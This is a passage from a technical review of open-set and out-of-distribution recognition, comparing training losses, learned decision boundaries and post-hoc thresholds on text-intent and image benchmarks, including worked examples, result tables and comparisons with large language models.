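The weather question has probabilities of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.66, so its loss is 1.38. The loss reaches its minimum of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ when all three probabilities are equal.

Outlier Exposure multiplies the outlier part by a weight $\lambda$, usually 0.5 for images. Van den Bergh and colleagues consider the two losses essentially equivalent apart from this weight. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) had already proposed a penalty on the divergence from equal probabilities, which differs from this outlier loss only by the constant $\ln K$. A higher weight makes the network less confident on outliers and on known examples that resemble them.

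If the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of length zero makes all logits zero and all probabilities equal. These losses therefore tend to shorten the vectors of outliers. Objectosphere, also from Dhamija and colleagues, adds an explicit penalty on length to the entropic open-set loss. In van den Bergh and colleagues' version it is

$$\lambda \times \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; \xi - \lVert\varphi\rVert^2\big) & \text{for a known example} \\ \lVert\varphi\rVert^2 & \text{for a known unknown}\end{cases}$$

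The constant $\xi$ is the squared length that the vectors of known examples should reach. If $\xi = 10$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and the vectors of both questions have a squared length of 5, each question receives a penalty of 0.05. Training lengthens the vector of the exchange-rate question and shortens that of the weather question. Raising $\lambda$ gives this separation more weight relative to classification.

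### A plain extra class

The simplest option is to label all known unknowns as class $K+1$ and train with the ordinary softmax loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}e^{z_k}}, \qquad y = K+1 \text{ for a known unknown}$$

Suppose the logit of the extra class is 0 for both questions. The table compares this loss with the others on the same two examples.

| Loss | Exchange-rate question (known) | Weather question (known unknown) |
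|---|---|---|
| Entropic open-set | 0.42 | 1.38 |
| Outlier Exposure, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Objectosphere | 0.47 | 1.43 |
| Extra class | 0.50 | 2.50 |

In each case, the known example contributes to the empirical risk and the known unknown represents unseen classes. The extra class has no explicit weight, so the balance depends on how many known unknowns the training set contains. An engineer can change the balance by adding more known unknowns or weighting their losses. Van den Bergh and colleagues also point out that a network can make probabilities equal by shrinking a feature vector to zero, but it needs a fairly long vector to give the extra class a probability near 1.

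The trained network can score a question by either one minus the probability of the extra class or the highest probability of any known class. For the exchange-rate question, these scores are 0.92 and 0.61, so with a cut-off of 0.7 the network would accept the question under the first score and reject it under the second. Van den Bergh and colleagues use the highest known probability.

Brignac and Mahalanobis use known unknowns to arrange distances instead. One network learns only to separate known from unknown, and another classifies the inputs that pass. The separating network compares a known example $a$ with another known example $b$ and a known unknown $u$:

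$$\lVert\varphi_a-\varphi_b\rVert^2 - \lVert\varphi_a-\varphi_u\rVert^2 + \beta$$

In the usual form of this triplet loss, negative values count as zero. With $a$ at (2, 4), $b$ at (6, 4), $u$ at (4, 0) and a margin $\beta$ of 5, the loss is 16 − 20 + 5 = 1. Here $a$ and $b$ can belong to different classes, because the other network's ordinary softmax loss handles the empirical risk. No weight combines the two losses, and $\beta$ only sets how much farther away the known unknown should be. Brignac and Mahalanobis say the margin indirectly bounds open space. But their rule accepts anything far enough from the mean of the known unknowns, so it rejects a ball around that mean and accepts the unbounded region outside it, as reciprocal points do.

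### What the weight on outliers means

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what these losses would learn with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that an input at $x$ is known rather than an outlier, and $P_k(x)$ the probability of class $k$ if it is known. With Outlier Exposure, the ideal network outputs

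$$p_k(x) = \pi(x)\,P_k(x) + \frac{1-\pi(x)}{K}$$

The extra-class network outputs $\pi(x)P_k(x)$ for each known class and $1-\pi(x)$ for the extra class. The weight $\lambda$ in Outlier Exposure acts as the assumed ratio of outliers to known inputs.

Suppose known messages are four times as dense as known unknowns at some point, and 90% of the known messages there concern lost cards. At $\lambda = 0.5$, $\pi$ is 4/4.5, or 0.89, and Outlier Exposure gives "lost card" a probability of 0.84. At $\lambda = 2$, $\pi$ falls to 0.67 and the probability falls to 0.71. An extra-class network trained with the same two ratios would give "lost card" probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60.

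Open-space risk treats the density of unseen inputs as constant. Losses that train on known unknowns replace that constant with the density of the known unknowns, so using uniform noise as the known unknowns would restore the constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier trained to separate known data from uniform noise ranks inputs by the density of the known data alone. They argue that this ranking reveals little about photographs of other classes. The 2017 paper on calibrated classifiers likewise found realistic images more useful than synthetic noise as training outliers, and recommended outliers close to the known data.

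### Confidence far from the data

None of these losses for known unknowns bounds the accepted region by itself. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from linear layers and ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. They proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the softmax probability of some class close to 1. Far enough out in a fixed direction, such a network is linear, so the gaps between its logits keep growing. Training on outliers changes the network's output where they lie but does not remove this growth. Objectosphere doesn't remove it either, because it sets a minimum feature length for known examples but no maximum.

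An extra class can reject distant inputs if its logit grows faster than the others. In the one-feature example with logits $x$ for lost card and $-x$ for failed top-up, an extra logit of the form $ax + b$ always loses to a known class on at least one side, whatever the slope $a$. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, use the squares of the features instead:

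$$z_{K+1} = \sum_d w_d\,\varphi_d^2 + b, \qquad w_d > 0$$

With $w = 0.25$ and $b = 0.75$, the extra class has the highest logit everywhere except between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3, the ranges that hold the training messages. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the extra class eventually has the highest logit in almost every direction.

They tested this with noise images multiplied by 10,000, using cut-offs that kept 95% of known images. Networks trained with Outlier Exposure on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 accepted all of these distant images, while networks with the squared logit accepted none. Networks with a plain extra class accepted 20% on average over five runs. If the reported error bars are standard errors, one run accepted every image and the other four accepted none. On ordinary test images, the plain and squared versions performed about equally.

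Pixel values are limited, so such distant images may never occur. Rashid and colleagues add that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, keeps the logits bounded. BERT uses layer normalisation, so a classifier built on BERT cannot produce arbitrarily long feature vectors for customer messages. A mortgage question can still land among the lost-card messages, where a larger logit far away does not help reject it.

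## Do learned boundaries beat thresholds on text?

On the standard text benchmarks, ADB does far better than a softmax score with a cut-off of 0.5. Its lead over simple rules with more sensible cut-offs is small, and in some settings there is none.

### The shared benchmark and the 2021 results

Most of the evidence comes from BANKING77, OOS and StackOverflow, the three datasets that Zhang and colleagues used for ADB. Their test sets contain 3,080, 5,700 and 6,000 messages respectively. The OOS test set includes 1,200 out-of-scope queries, which count as unseen at every known-class ratio. All the methods build on the same BERT model, and the training and validation sets contain only known classes.

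The table shows the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 with 25% of the classes known. The last row shows the calculated accuracy of a system that rejects every message.

| Method | BANKING77 | OOS | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cut-off 0.5 | 43.67 | 47.02 | 28.67 |
| OpenMax | 49.94 | 68.50 | 40.28 |
| DOC | 56.99 | 74.97 | 42.74 |
| DeepUnk | 64.21 | 81.43 | 47.84 |
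| ADB | 78.85 | 87.59 | 86.72 |
| Reject everything | 75.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 |

BANKING77 has 40 test messages per intent. With 19 intents known, 2,320 of the 3,080 messages belong to unseen intents, so a system that rejects every message is right 75.3% of the time. ADB beats this baseline by only 3.5 points, and DeepUnk, the strongest competing method in 2021, scores 11 points below the baseline.

Macro F1, which averages F1 across classes, is a better guide than accuracy. A classifier that rejects every input scores zero on each known intent, so its macro F1 on BANKING77 is only about 4. ADB scored 71.62 and DeepUnk 61.36, so ADB's lead is real. F1 for the unseen class alone is as misleading as accuracy, because rejecting every input scores 85.9 on BANKING77, higher than ADB's 84.56.

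ADB's lead also depends on how many classes are known. With 75% of classes known, its F1 was 1.7 points above DeepUnk's on BANKING77 and 2.3 points above it on OOS. ADB kept a large advantage only on StackOverflow, where it scored 6.2 points above OpenMax, the second-best method.

### The 2025 rerun

*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* compares ten methods on the same datasets, averaging five runs for each setting. The table gives accuracy for five of them and for the reject-everything baseline. KNNCL trains features with contrastive learning and rejects outliers by their local outlier factor (LOF).

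| Dataset | Known classes | Reject everything | Softmax, 0.5 | DOC | KNNCL | ADB | EliDecide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 25% | 75 | 40.35 | 61.19 | 85.72 | 81.50 | 85.81 |
| BANKING77 | 50% | 50 | 53.80 | 75.30 | 82.61 | 79.35 | 82.90 |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 25 | 74.21 | 81.23 | 77.35 | 80.72 | 81.97 |
| OOS | 25% | 80 | 53.05 | 81.32 | 92.95 | 89.03 | 92.57 |
| OOS | 50% | 61 | 74.30 | 84.18 | 89.07 | 87.21 | 90.56 |
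| OOS | 75% | 41 | 76.91 | 86.90 | 84.96 | 86.85 | 88.98 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 75 | 27.69 | 38.88 | 83.26 | 87.19 | 90.74 |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 50 | 49.50 | 53.81 | 84.84 | 85.60 | 87.86 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 25 | 69.99 | 72.01 | 83.87 | 82.98 | 84.93 |

EliDecide has the highest accuracy in eight of the nine rows, but it trains on pseudo-open samples and uses different features, so its results are weak evidence about ADB's loss. ADB no longer beats DOC everywhere, even though DOC sets its cut-offs by a fixed rule, without a boundary loss. At 75% known classes, DOC matches ADB's accuracy on OOS and slightly exceeds it on BANKING77. Its F1 is 0.7 points higher on OOS and 1.2 points higher on BANKING77.

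### A weak opponent

The softmax threshold was a poor test of thresholding because every paper in this line of work fixed the cut-off at 0.5. A trained network gives most messages a higher probability than that, including messages with unseen intents. If softmax correctly labelled 90% of the messages with known intents in the 2021 BANKING77 results, its overall accuracy implies that it rejected only about 28% of those with unseen intents.

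One of Zhang and colleagues' own observations also suggests that the choice of threshold affected the results. Softmax and DOC often did better when trained on fewer labelled messages. They suggest that a network with less training is less confident, so more unseen messages fall below the threshold. A higher threshold might have had a similar effect without giving up training data.

The benchmark's rules allow a better choice of softmax cut-off. An engineer can't use unseen messages to set it, but could choose a cut-off that keeps, say, 95% of the known validation messages. None of the three papers on ADB, DA-ADB and EliDecide reports this test, so they don't show how much of ADB's lead over softmax would remain.

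### Thresholds on local density

KNNCL offers a fairer comparison. In the rerun, its cut-off treats 5% of the known training messages as outliers, a quantile rule that an engineer could apply to any score. Averaged over the three ratios, KNNCL was more accurate than ADB on BANKING77 (81.89% against 80.52%) and OOS (88.99% against 87.70%), but less accurate on StackOverflow (83.99% against 85.26%). Their F1 scores were within 0.8 points of each other on every dataset.

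On BANKING77, which method scores higher depends on the share of classes that are known, which the averages don't show. KNNCL's F1 is 4.1 points above ADB's when a quarter of the classes are known and 3.4 points below it when three quarters are. A strict cut-off does little harm when most messages should be rejected, but more when most belong to known classes.

KNNCL also benefits from its contrastive features, probably a great deal. In the DA-ADB paper, Zhang and colleagues applied LOF, a density threshold, without those features, and its accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. With 25% of the classes known, it nearly matched ADB's learned boundary on OOS, at 87.77% against 88.30%. On StackOverflow it scored 25.02%, about what a system would get by labeling every known message correctly and never rejecting anything.

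The ellipsoid paper also varied the LOF cut-off on OOS. With a quarter of the classes known, LOF's F1 rose from 68.03 to 83.80 as the share of training messages treated as outliers fell from 30% to 5%, compared with 79.18 for ADB. At the other two known-class ratios, LOF also did best at 5%, but its scores of 84.93 and 86.21 were below ADB's 85.77 and 88.83. Since 5% was the smallest share tested, LOF might have matched ADB with a lower one.

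### Radii at a preset coverage

The most direct alternative to ADB is a ball whose radius is not learned. Zou and colleagues set each radius so that the ball contained a chosen fraction of the class's training messages, and measured F1 over all classes on OOS.

| Boundary | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 90% coverage | 79.25 | 79.13 | 80.24 | 79.54 |
| Ball, 95% coverage | 82.24 | 83.17 | 84.89 | 83.43 |
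| Ball, 97.5% coverage | 83.20 | 85.05 | 87.04 | 85.10 |
| Ball, 98.75% coverage | 82.49 | 86.00 | 88.25 | 85.58 |
| Ball, 100% coverage | 80.07 | 86.64 | 89.28 | 85.33 |
| ADB | 79.18 | 85.77 | 88.83 | 84.59 |
| DA-ADB | 80.51 | 86.62 | 88.53 | 85.22 |
| EliDecide | 84.48 | 88.57 | 90.21 | 87.75 |

A ball that reaches the farthest training message beats ADB by 0.4 to 0.9 points at all three ratios. At 98.75% coverage, the preset balls also have a higher average than DA-ADB.

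These comparisons slightly favour the preset balls, which used EliDecide's contrastive features, scaled to length 1. Without the scaling, EliDecide itself scored 3.0 points lower at a ratio of 25%, so the features alone could explain the preset balls' lead over ADB. A clean test would fit both kinds of radius to the same features, but the ellipsoid paper doesn't include one. Still, the results provide no evidence that the boundary loss produces better radii than a quantile does.

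The best coverage depends on the share of test messages that are unseen. It is 97.5% when that share is 80%, and 100% when it is 61% or 41%. With 100 training messages per intent, the two coverages differ by only three messages per intent. Including those three lowers F1 by 3.1 points when 80% of test messages are unseen and raises it by 2.2 points when 41% are. Zou and colleagues conclude that no single coverage suits every share and that boundaries need training. But ADB's training doesn't use the share either, and using any one of the three highest coverages throughout gives a better average than ADB.

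EliDecide beats the balls by 0.9 to 1.9 points, even when the balls use the best coverage for each ratio. Both methods use the same features, so this is better evidence for a learned boundary. The gain could come from the ellipsoid's shape, the pseudo-open samples that help to fit it, or both.

A 2026 result also favours simple radii. Xu and colleagues set theirs by formula, on features from a language model they did not fine-tune. They report a higher F1 for the unseen class than ADB, DA-ADB and five other methods in every setting, by 0.85 to 17.12 points. However, they used a different language model and split the data differently, and rejecting too much can raise this F1.

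### Scores that change from paper to paper

Differences of one or two points mean less because the baselines are unstable. For example, DOC's accuracy varies widely across three papers from the same research group, although all three used BERT and the same rule for setting the cut-offs.

| Dataset and known-class ratio | ADB paper | DA-ADB paper | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, 25% | 56.99 | 70.31 | 61.19 |
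| OOS, 25% | 74.97 | 86.08 | 81.32 |
| StackOverflow, 25% | 42.74 | 57.75 | 38.88 |
| StackOverflow, 50% | 52.53 | 73.88 | 53.81 |

ADB's accuracy moved by less than 3 points in each of these settings, so its lead over DOC on OOS is 12.6 points in the first paper and 2.2 in the second. Chance explains part of the variation. In the rerun, DOC's accuracy on BANKING77 had a standard deviation of about 8 points across the five runs at 25%. On StackOverflow at 50%, the standard deviation was about 3 points, but the last two papers differ by 20 points. None of the papers explains the difference.

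The Tsinghua University group developed ADB, DA-ADB and EliDecide, as well as *TEXTOIR*, the software platform on which it ran the later comparisons. In the rerun, the group's earlier methods scored about as well as in their original papers, but other groups' methods scored worse. The table gives F1 over all classes with 25% of the classes known, first as originally published and then in the rerun.

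| Method | BANKING77 | OOS | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADB | 71.62 → 73.21 | 77.19 → 79.18 | 80.83 → 80.19 |
| DA-ADB | 73.73 → 74.75 | 79.92 → 80.51 | 82.83 → 83.44 |
| CLAB | 75.87 → 72.85 | 81.26 → 78.24 | 86.03 → 73.61 |
| MOGB | 75.19 → 64.34 | not tested originally | 84.43 → 70.91 |

This pattern means that the ranking of CLAB and MOGB below ADB depends on who ran the experiment. It needn't be a sign of bias, since researchers know how to run their own code and the rerun took the other groups' settings from their released programs.

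MOGB is the clearest case of a result that failed to reproduce. Li and colleagues reported 83.08% accuracy on BANKING77 at 25%, but the rerun scored 70.56%, which is lower than rejecting every message would score. The rerun set each radius to the largest distance in the ball, while Li and colleagues describe using the mean. Larger balls accept more unseen messages, so this might explain the drop at 25%. It explains the drop at 75% less well, because there are fewer unseen messages but F1 fell further, from 86.82 to 71.98.

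Both papers also contain clerical errors. An appendix to the ellipsoid paper gives MOGB a much better result on BANKING77, but that row is an exact copy of the OOS row. On StackOverflow, Li and colleagues report an F1 of 84.43 over all classes, 87.80 over the known classes and 94.42 for the unseen class, but an overall score cannot be lower than both of its parts. A known-class F1 of about 82.4 would fit the other two figures.

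The evidence for thresholds has similar problems. Rashwan and colleagues report that DROID, which applies a single softmax cut-off of 0.7, beats ADB. On BANKING77 with 25% of classes known, DROID's F1 is 85.04 on known classes and 96.63 on the unseen class, compared with 70.92 and 85.05 for ADB. But the ADB figures are identical to those in the DA-ADB paper, whose BANKING77 test set contained only banking questions. DROID's test set adds 1,200 out-of-scope queries from OOS. For a system that rejects every query, that addition alone raises unseen-class F1 from 85.9 to 90.3.

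DROID also trains on known unknowns and uses two sentence encoders, one of them adapted to text from OOS. In a separate test, Rashwan and colleagues replaced the adapted encoder with a generic one. Known-class F1 on BANKING77 fell from 90.82 to 65.61, and unseen-class F1 from 95.55 to 89.84, just below the reject-everything score. Both versions used the cut-off, so most of DROID's success on this dataset comes from the features.

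### Large language models

In 2025, Zou and colleagues also prompted a large language model to do the whole task. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024. The table shows accuracy on BANKING77.

| System | 25% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 23.60 | 42.16 |
| Llama 3, prompt with five examples | 29.60 | 44.60 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned on known intents | 26.00 | 70.03 |
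| Fine-tuned Llama 3 features with ellipsoids | 83.70 | 73.73 |
| BERT features with ellipsoids (EliDecide) | 85.81 | 81.97 |

At a ratio of 25%, a system that labels every known message correctly but never rejects anything scores 24.7%. The fine-tuned model scored 26.00%, so it rejected almost nothing. This is unsurprising, since none of its fine-tuning examples had "unknown" as the answer. The same model's features worked well with ellipsoids, so they separated many unseen messages from the known ones, but the model's answers did not reflect that separation.

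Newer models reject out-of-scope messages much better. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The study gave Haiku the list of all 150 OOS intents and no training examples, and trained RoBERTa on all the intents plus a class of out-of-scope examples. The test had 4,500 in-scope messages and 1,000 out-of-scope ones.

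| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompt only | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Claude. Judging from the F1 scores, about 98% of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, compared with 84% of Claude's. Claude caught 275 more out-of-scope messages but also rejected roughly 150 more in-scope ones. RoBERTa chose its most probable class with no adjustable cut-off, and a stricter rule for accepting messages as in-scope might have brought its mix of errors closer to Claude's. Claude's median response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa.

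Rodrigues and Vas did not test ADB. In the DA-ADB paper, ADB gets an unseen-class F1 of 84.85 on the same dataset with 75% of the classes known, almost equal to Claude's 85.0. The comparison is loose because the test sets differed. Only 18% of Claude's test messages were unseen, compared with 41% of ADB's, which made a high F1 harder for Claude to reach. But many of ADB's unseen messages came from hidden intents that may closely resemble known ones, while Claude only had to reject requests outside all 150 intents.

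In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) tested current models on everyday requests and support tickets, each with a short list of options. Half of the 900 cases had no correct option, so a system that always abstains would score 50%. The last column shows how often a system chose an option with at least 90% confidence when none was correct. For Claude and GPT, confidence means the model's stated confidence.

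| System | Correct decisions | Confident choice when nothing fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9 | 26.0 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0 | 1.1 |
| ZeroPoint | 53.6 | 7.8 |

The best model scores only 10 points higher than always abstaining would. Part of the difficulty is choosing the right option when there is one. ZeroPoint, Marín's own small model, correctly abstained in 68% of the cases with no correct option, but its total implies that it chose correctly in only 39% of the others. Models with nearly equal accuracy differ widely in the last column. A cut-off of 0.9 on stated confidence would stop almost all of Claude Opus's false acceptances, but GPT-6.1 Sol would still accept an option in about a quarter of the cases where nothing fits.

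Marín's study doesn't include a boundary method either, but it compares ways of rejecting with the same encoder and training data. ZeroPoint takes a message and its options together as input, so deleting the correct option from a list creates a training example in which no option fits. Marín did this in 30% of 76,211 lists, or about 23,000 examples. By comparison, RoBERTa had 250 out-of-scope examples in Rodrigues and Vas's test.

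ZeroPoint scores each option and abstains if no score exceeds a fixed level, which it learns together with the scores. A version with a learned rejection class was correct equally often, although ZeroPoint was slightly better at separating cases where an option fits from cases where none does. A softmax threshold on a model trained without examples where no option fits did far worse. Most of the benefit came from those examples, and the form of the rejection rule mattered much less.

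## Do training losses beat post-hoc scores on images?

When training uses only known classes, a specialised loss improves on a well-trained ordinary image classifier by about a point at most. Training on known unknowns can help more, but two popular losses that use them make results worse when the known unknowns look like the known classes.

### How better training closed the gap

Until 2021, papers on open-set image recognition routinely reported large gains over an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argued that better training could have given ordinary classifiers many of the same gains. They trained the small network used in earlier papers for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing. They also replaced the softmax score with the maximum logit.

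The six tests used small images of digits, house numbers and everyday objects. The hardest, TinyImageNet, had 20 known and 180 unseen classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The ARPL results are for the full version, which also generates artificial images.

| System | TinyImageNet | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, earlier training | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| Softmax score, better training | 82.7 | 92.8 |
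| Maximum logit, better training | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| ARPL, earlier training | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| ARPL, better training | 82.5 | 94.5 |

Better training added almost 14 points to the ordinary classifier, and the maximum logit added 1.7 more. ARPL's published lead of 14 points disappeared.

Vaze and colleagues also found that networks with higher accuracy on the known classes were better at rejecting unseen ones. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. The datasets must explain part of this, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from unseen classes. But the correlation was also at least 0.99 among ResNets, a family of image networks, all tested on the same ImageNet photographs. The researchers suggest this is because a more accurate classifier is also better calibrated, so its confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong.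 That argument only covers known classes, because calibration on birds in the training set does not determine how confident a network will be about a new species.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark provides harder tests by sorting unseen birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet classes by their similarity to the known ones. On the more similar bird species, the maximum logit beat ARPL, with an AUROC of 79.3 against 75.5. On ImageNet, ARPL was ahead by about a point or less in AUROC but slightly behind in the area under the OSCR curve. Similarity mattered far more than the number of unseen classes, so openness, which counts classes and ignores similarity, is a poor guide to difficulty. Choosing similar ImageNet classes instead of dissimilar ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, whereas going from 1,000 to 10,000 unseen classes lowered it by only about 0.6.

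*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared methods from both fields and found that methods that did well in one field tended to do well in the other. Outlier Exposure, which trains on known unknowns, was the best method on the standard benchmarks but performed poorly on larger ones. Scores that depend on the length of the feature vector were consistently promising.

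Much of this held up in tests from 2026. ARPL still adds little. At scale, Outlier Exposure still performs poorly and length-sensitive scores still do well. However, the maximum logit is no longer the best of those scores, and one simple way of using known unknowns beats an ordinary classifier.

Newer losses have not settled the dispute. Bahavan and colleagues report gains of up to 4.7% on the Semantic Shift Benchmark from adjusting label smoothing for each example. The baselines were the same specialised losses without the adjustment, so the gains don't show that such losses beat a well-trained ordinary classifier.

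The choice of network can matter more than either the loss or the score. Bhatti and colleagues compared scores on three pre-trained networks with six known and four unseen CIFAR-10 classes. Switching from softmax to the energy score raised AUROC by 3 to 5 points, while switching from a ResNet to CLIP raised it by at least about 23 points with every score. CLIP's pre-training data may include many pictures of the "unseen" classes, so some of that gain may not carry over to classes absent from that data.

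### Five training methods and five scores

Van den Bergh and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained networks using five methods: the ordinary softmax loss, ARPL (without the image generator), an extra class for known unknowns, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere. They then applied five scores to each network: softmax, maximum logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST. Maximum logit, PostMax and GHOST are magnitude-aware, meaning they depend on the length of the feature vector.

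The small tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, have four known classes from CIFAR-10. Their 10 or 50 unseen classes and an equal number of known-unknown classes come from CIFAR-100. The large tests are the three ImageNet protocols of Palechor and colleagues. The known unknowns look little like the known classes in the easy protocol and increasingly like them in the medium and hard ones.

With the plain softmax score, the areas under the OSCR curve, in per cent, were as follows.

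| Training | CIFAR+50 | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, medium | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 90.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 |
| ARPL | 90.6 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 78.4 |
| Extra class | 96.3 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.2 | 77.4 | 66.9 | 77.7 |
| Objectosphere | 96.2 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 |

The columns are not comparable with one another, since each protocol has its own known classes.

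Training with known unknowns adds as much as 5.9 points on CIFAR+50. Using the maximum logit as the score recovers some of this gain without them, bringing the ordinary network to 92.5. ARPL adds only 0.2 points on CIFAR+50 and between 0.3 and 1.2 on ImageNet. Van den Bergh and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs for ImageNet, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

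The benefit of known unknowns vanishes on the hard protocol. The next table shows all 25 combinations there.

| Training | Softmax | Maximum logit | OpenMax | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| ARPL | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Extra class | 77.8 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 77.7 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
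| Objectosphere | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

Outlier Exposure falls below the plain baseline of 78.1 with every score. Objectosphere matches the baseline with softmax, falls below it with three other scores and slightly exceeds it with GHOST. The extra class with PostMax gives the best result, 79.7, which is 0.8 points above the ordinary network with PostMax.

With GHOST, the network with the extra class scores 3.1 points higher than the ordinary network on the medium protocol and 1.1 points higher on the easy one. This advantage depends on the score, since with plain softmax on the hard protocol, the network with the extra class also falls below the baseline.

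Results on the medium protocol were similar when van den Bergh and colleagues replaced the ResNet with a transformer. The extra class with a magnitude-aware score again performed best, and Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere again fell below the baseline with the softmax score.

### Magnitude collapse

Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere work very well on CIFAR but fail on ImageNet, which Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute to what they call magnitude collapse. Both losses train the network to give known unknowns short feature vectors. This works if the known unknowns look nothing like the known classes. But a network gives similar images similar features, so if a known class resembles the known unknowns, its vectors shrink too.

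Suppose a network with two features, which also serve as its logits, places the digit 1 at (10, 0) and the digit 7 at (0, 10). The letter "l", a known unknown, starts at (9, 1), close to the 1s. Training pulls the "l" towards (0, 0), and many 1s move with it, to around (0.5, 0).

The 1s now overlap with the letters and are easy to confuse with other digits. The softmax probability of "1" falls from above 0.9999 at (10, 0) to 0.62 at (0.5, 0). A slightly unusual 1 that lands at (0.5, 0.6) gets the label "7", although the same shift of 0.6 would not have changed the label at the original length. No post-hoc score can undo this, because it is computed only from these features.

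PostMax has another problem with such networks because it divides the logit by the length of the feature vector. Dividing by a length below 1 increases the score, whereas PostMax is meant to lower the scores of long vectors. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore added 1 to every length. They also tried multiplying by the length, but Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere still did badly with PostMax at large scale.

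On the hard protocol, known classes with shorter vectors did worse under Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere. A class's average vector length explained up to 38% of the variation between classes in how often the system accepted and correctly labelled their images. On the easy protocol, it often explained less than 10%. Accuracy on the hard protocol's known classes also fell, from 85.7% with the softmax loss to 84.6% with Outlier Exposure and 84.9% with Objectosphere.

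To see the effect in individual classes, van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset. The letters "a" to "m" served as known unknowns, and "n" to "z" as unseen classes. The letters "i" and "l" can look just like a 1, and "g" can look like a 9. The table shows the percentage of each digit that the systems accepted and labelled correctly, from the worst of the five scores to the best.

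| Training | Digits other than 1 and 9 | Digit 1 | Digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 86.7–97.9 | 94.1–97.6 | 89.5–91.9 |
| ARPL | 83.8–98.0 | 86.7–96.9 | 89.5–92.2 |
| Extra class | 95.2–99.5 | 67.0–94.8 | 92.4–95.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.7–99.8 | 65.7–86.6 | 94.2–97.2 |
| Objectosphere | 97.7–99.6 | 58.1–88.7 | 93.6–95.3 |

The results for the digit 1 fit the explanation well. With Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, even the best score leaves more than a tenth of the 1s rejected or mislabelled. The extra class can also do badly, with only 67.0% of 1s accepted and labelled correctly, but its best score raises this to 94.8%, so that network evidently still separates most 1s from the letters. Some loss is unavoidable because a system that rejects every handwritten "l" must also reject the 1s that look identical.

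The digit 9's vectors shrank too, and it did worse than most other digits under these losses, but it still did better than in the ordinary network. Shorter vectors alone therefore don't always reduce recognition.

Training with an extra class largely avoids the collapse because predicting that class confidently requires a fairly long feature vector. Training therefore doesn't reward shrinking the vectors of the letters, or of the digits that resemble them, towards zero. The network's feature lengths stay close to those of an ordinary network, the kind PostMax and GHOST were designed for.

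Van den Bergh and colleagues use this to dispute an earlier explanation. By their account, Wang and colleagues had blamed Outlier Exposure's failure on the data, saying either that the known unknowns were too unlike the unseen classes or that the known classes were too like them. The extra class succeeded with the same images, so the data alone cannot be the cause. On the hard protocol, this argument holds for every score except plain softmax, where the extra class did about as well as the other two losses.

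### Why gains add up without known unknowns

If training uses only known classes, the gains from a better loss and a better score roughly add up. On the easy ImageNet protocol, switching from the softmax score to GHOST adds 1.5 points whether the network was trained with the softmax loss or ARPL. Switching from the softmax loss to ARPL adds 0.8, and making both changes adds 2.3, from 75.6 to 77.9. On the medium protocol, the separate gains are 4.2 and 1.2, and the combined gain is 5.2, close to their sum of 5.4.

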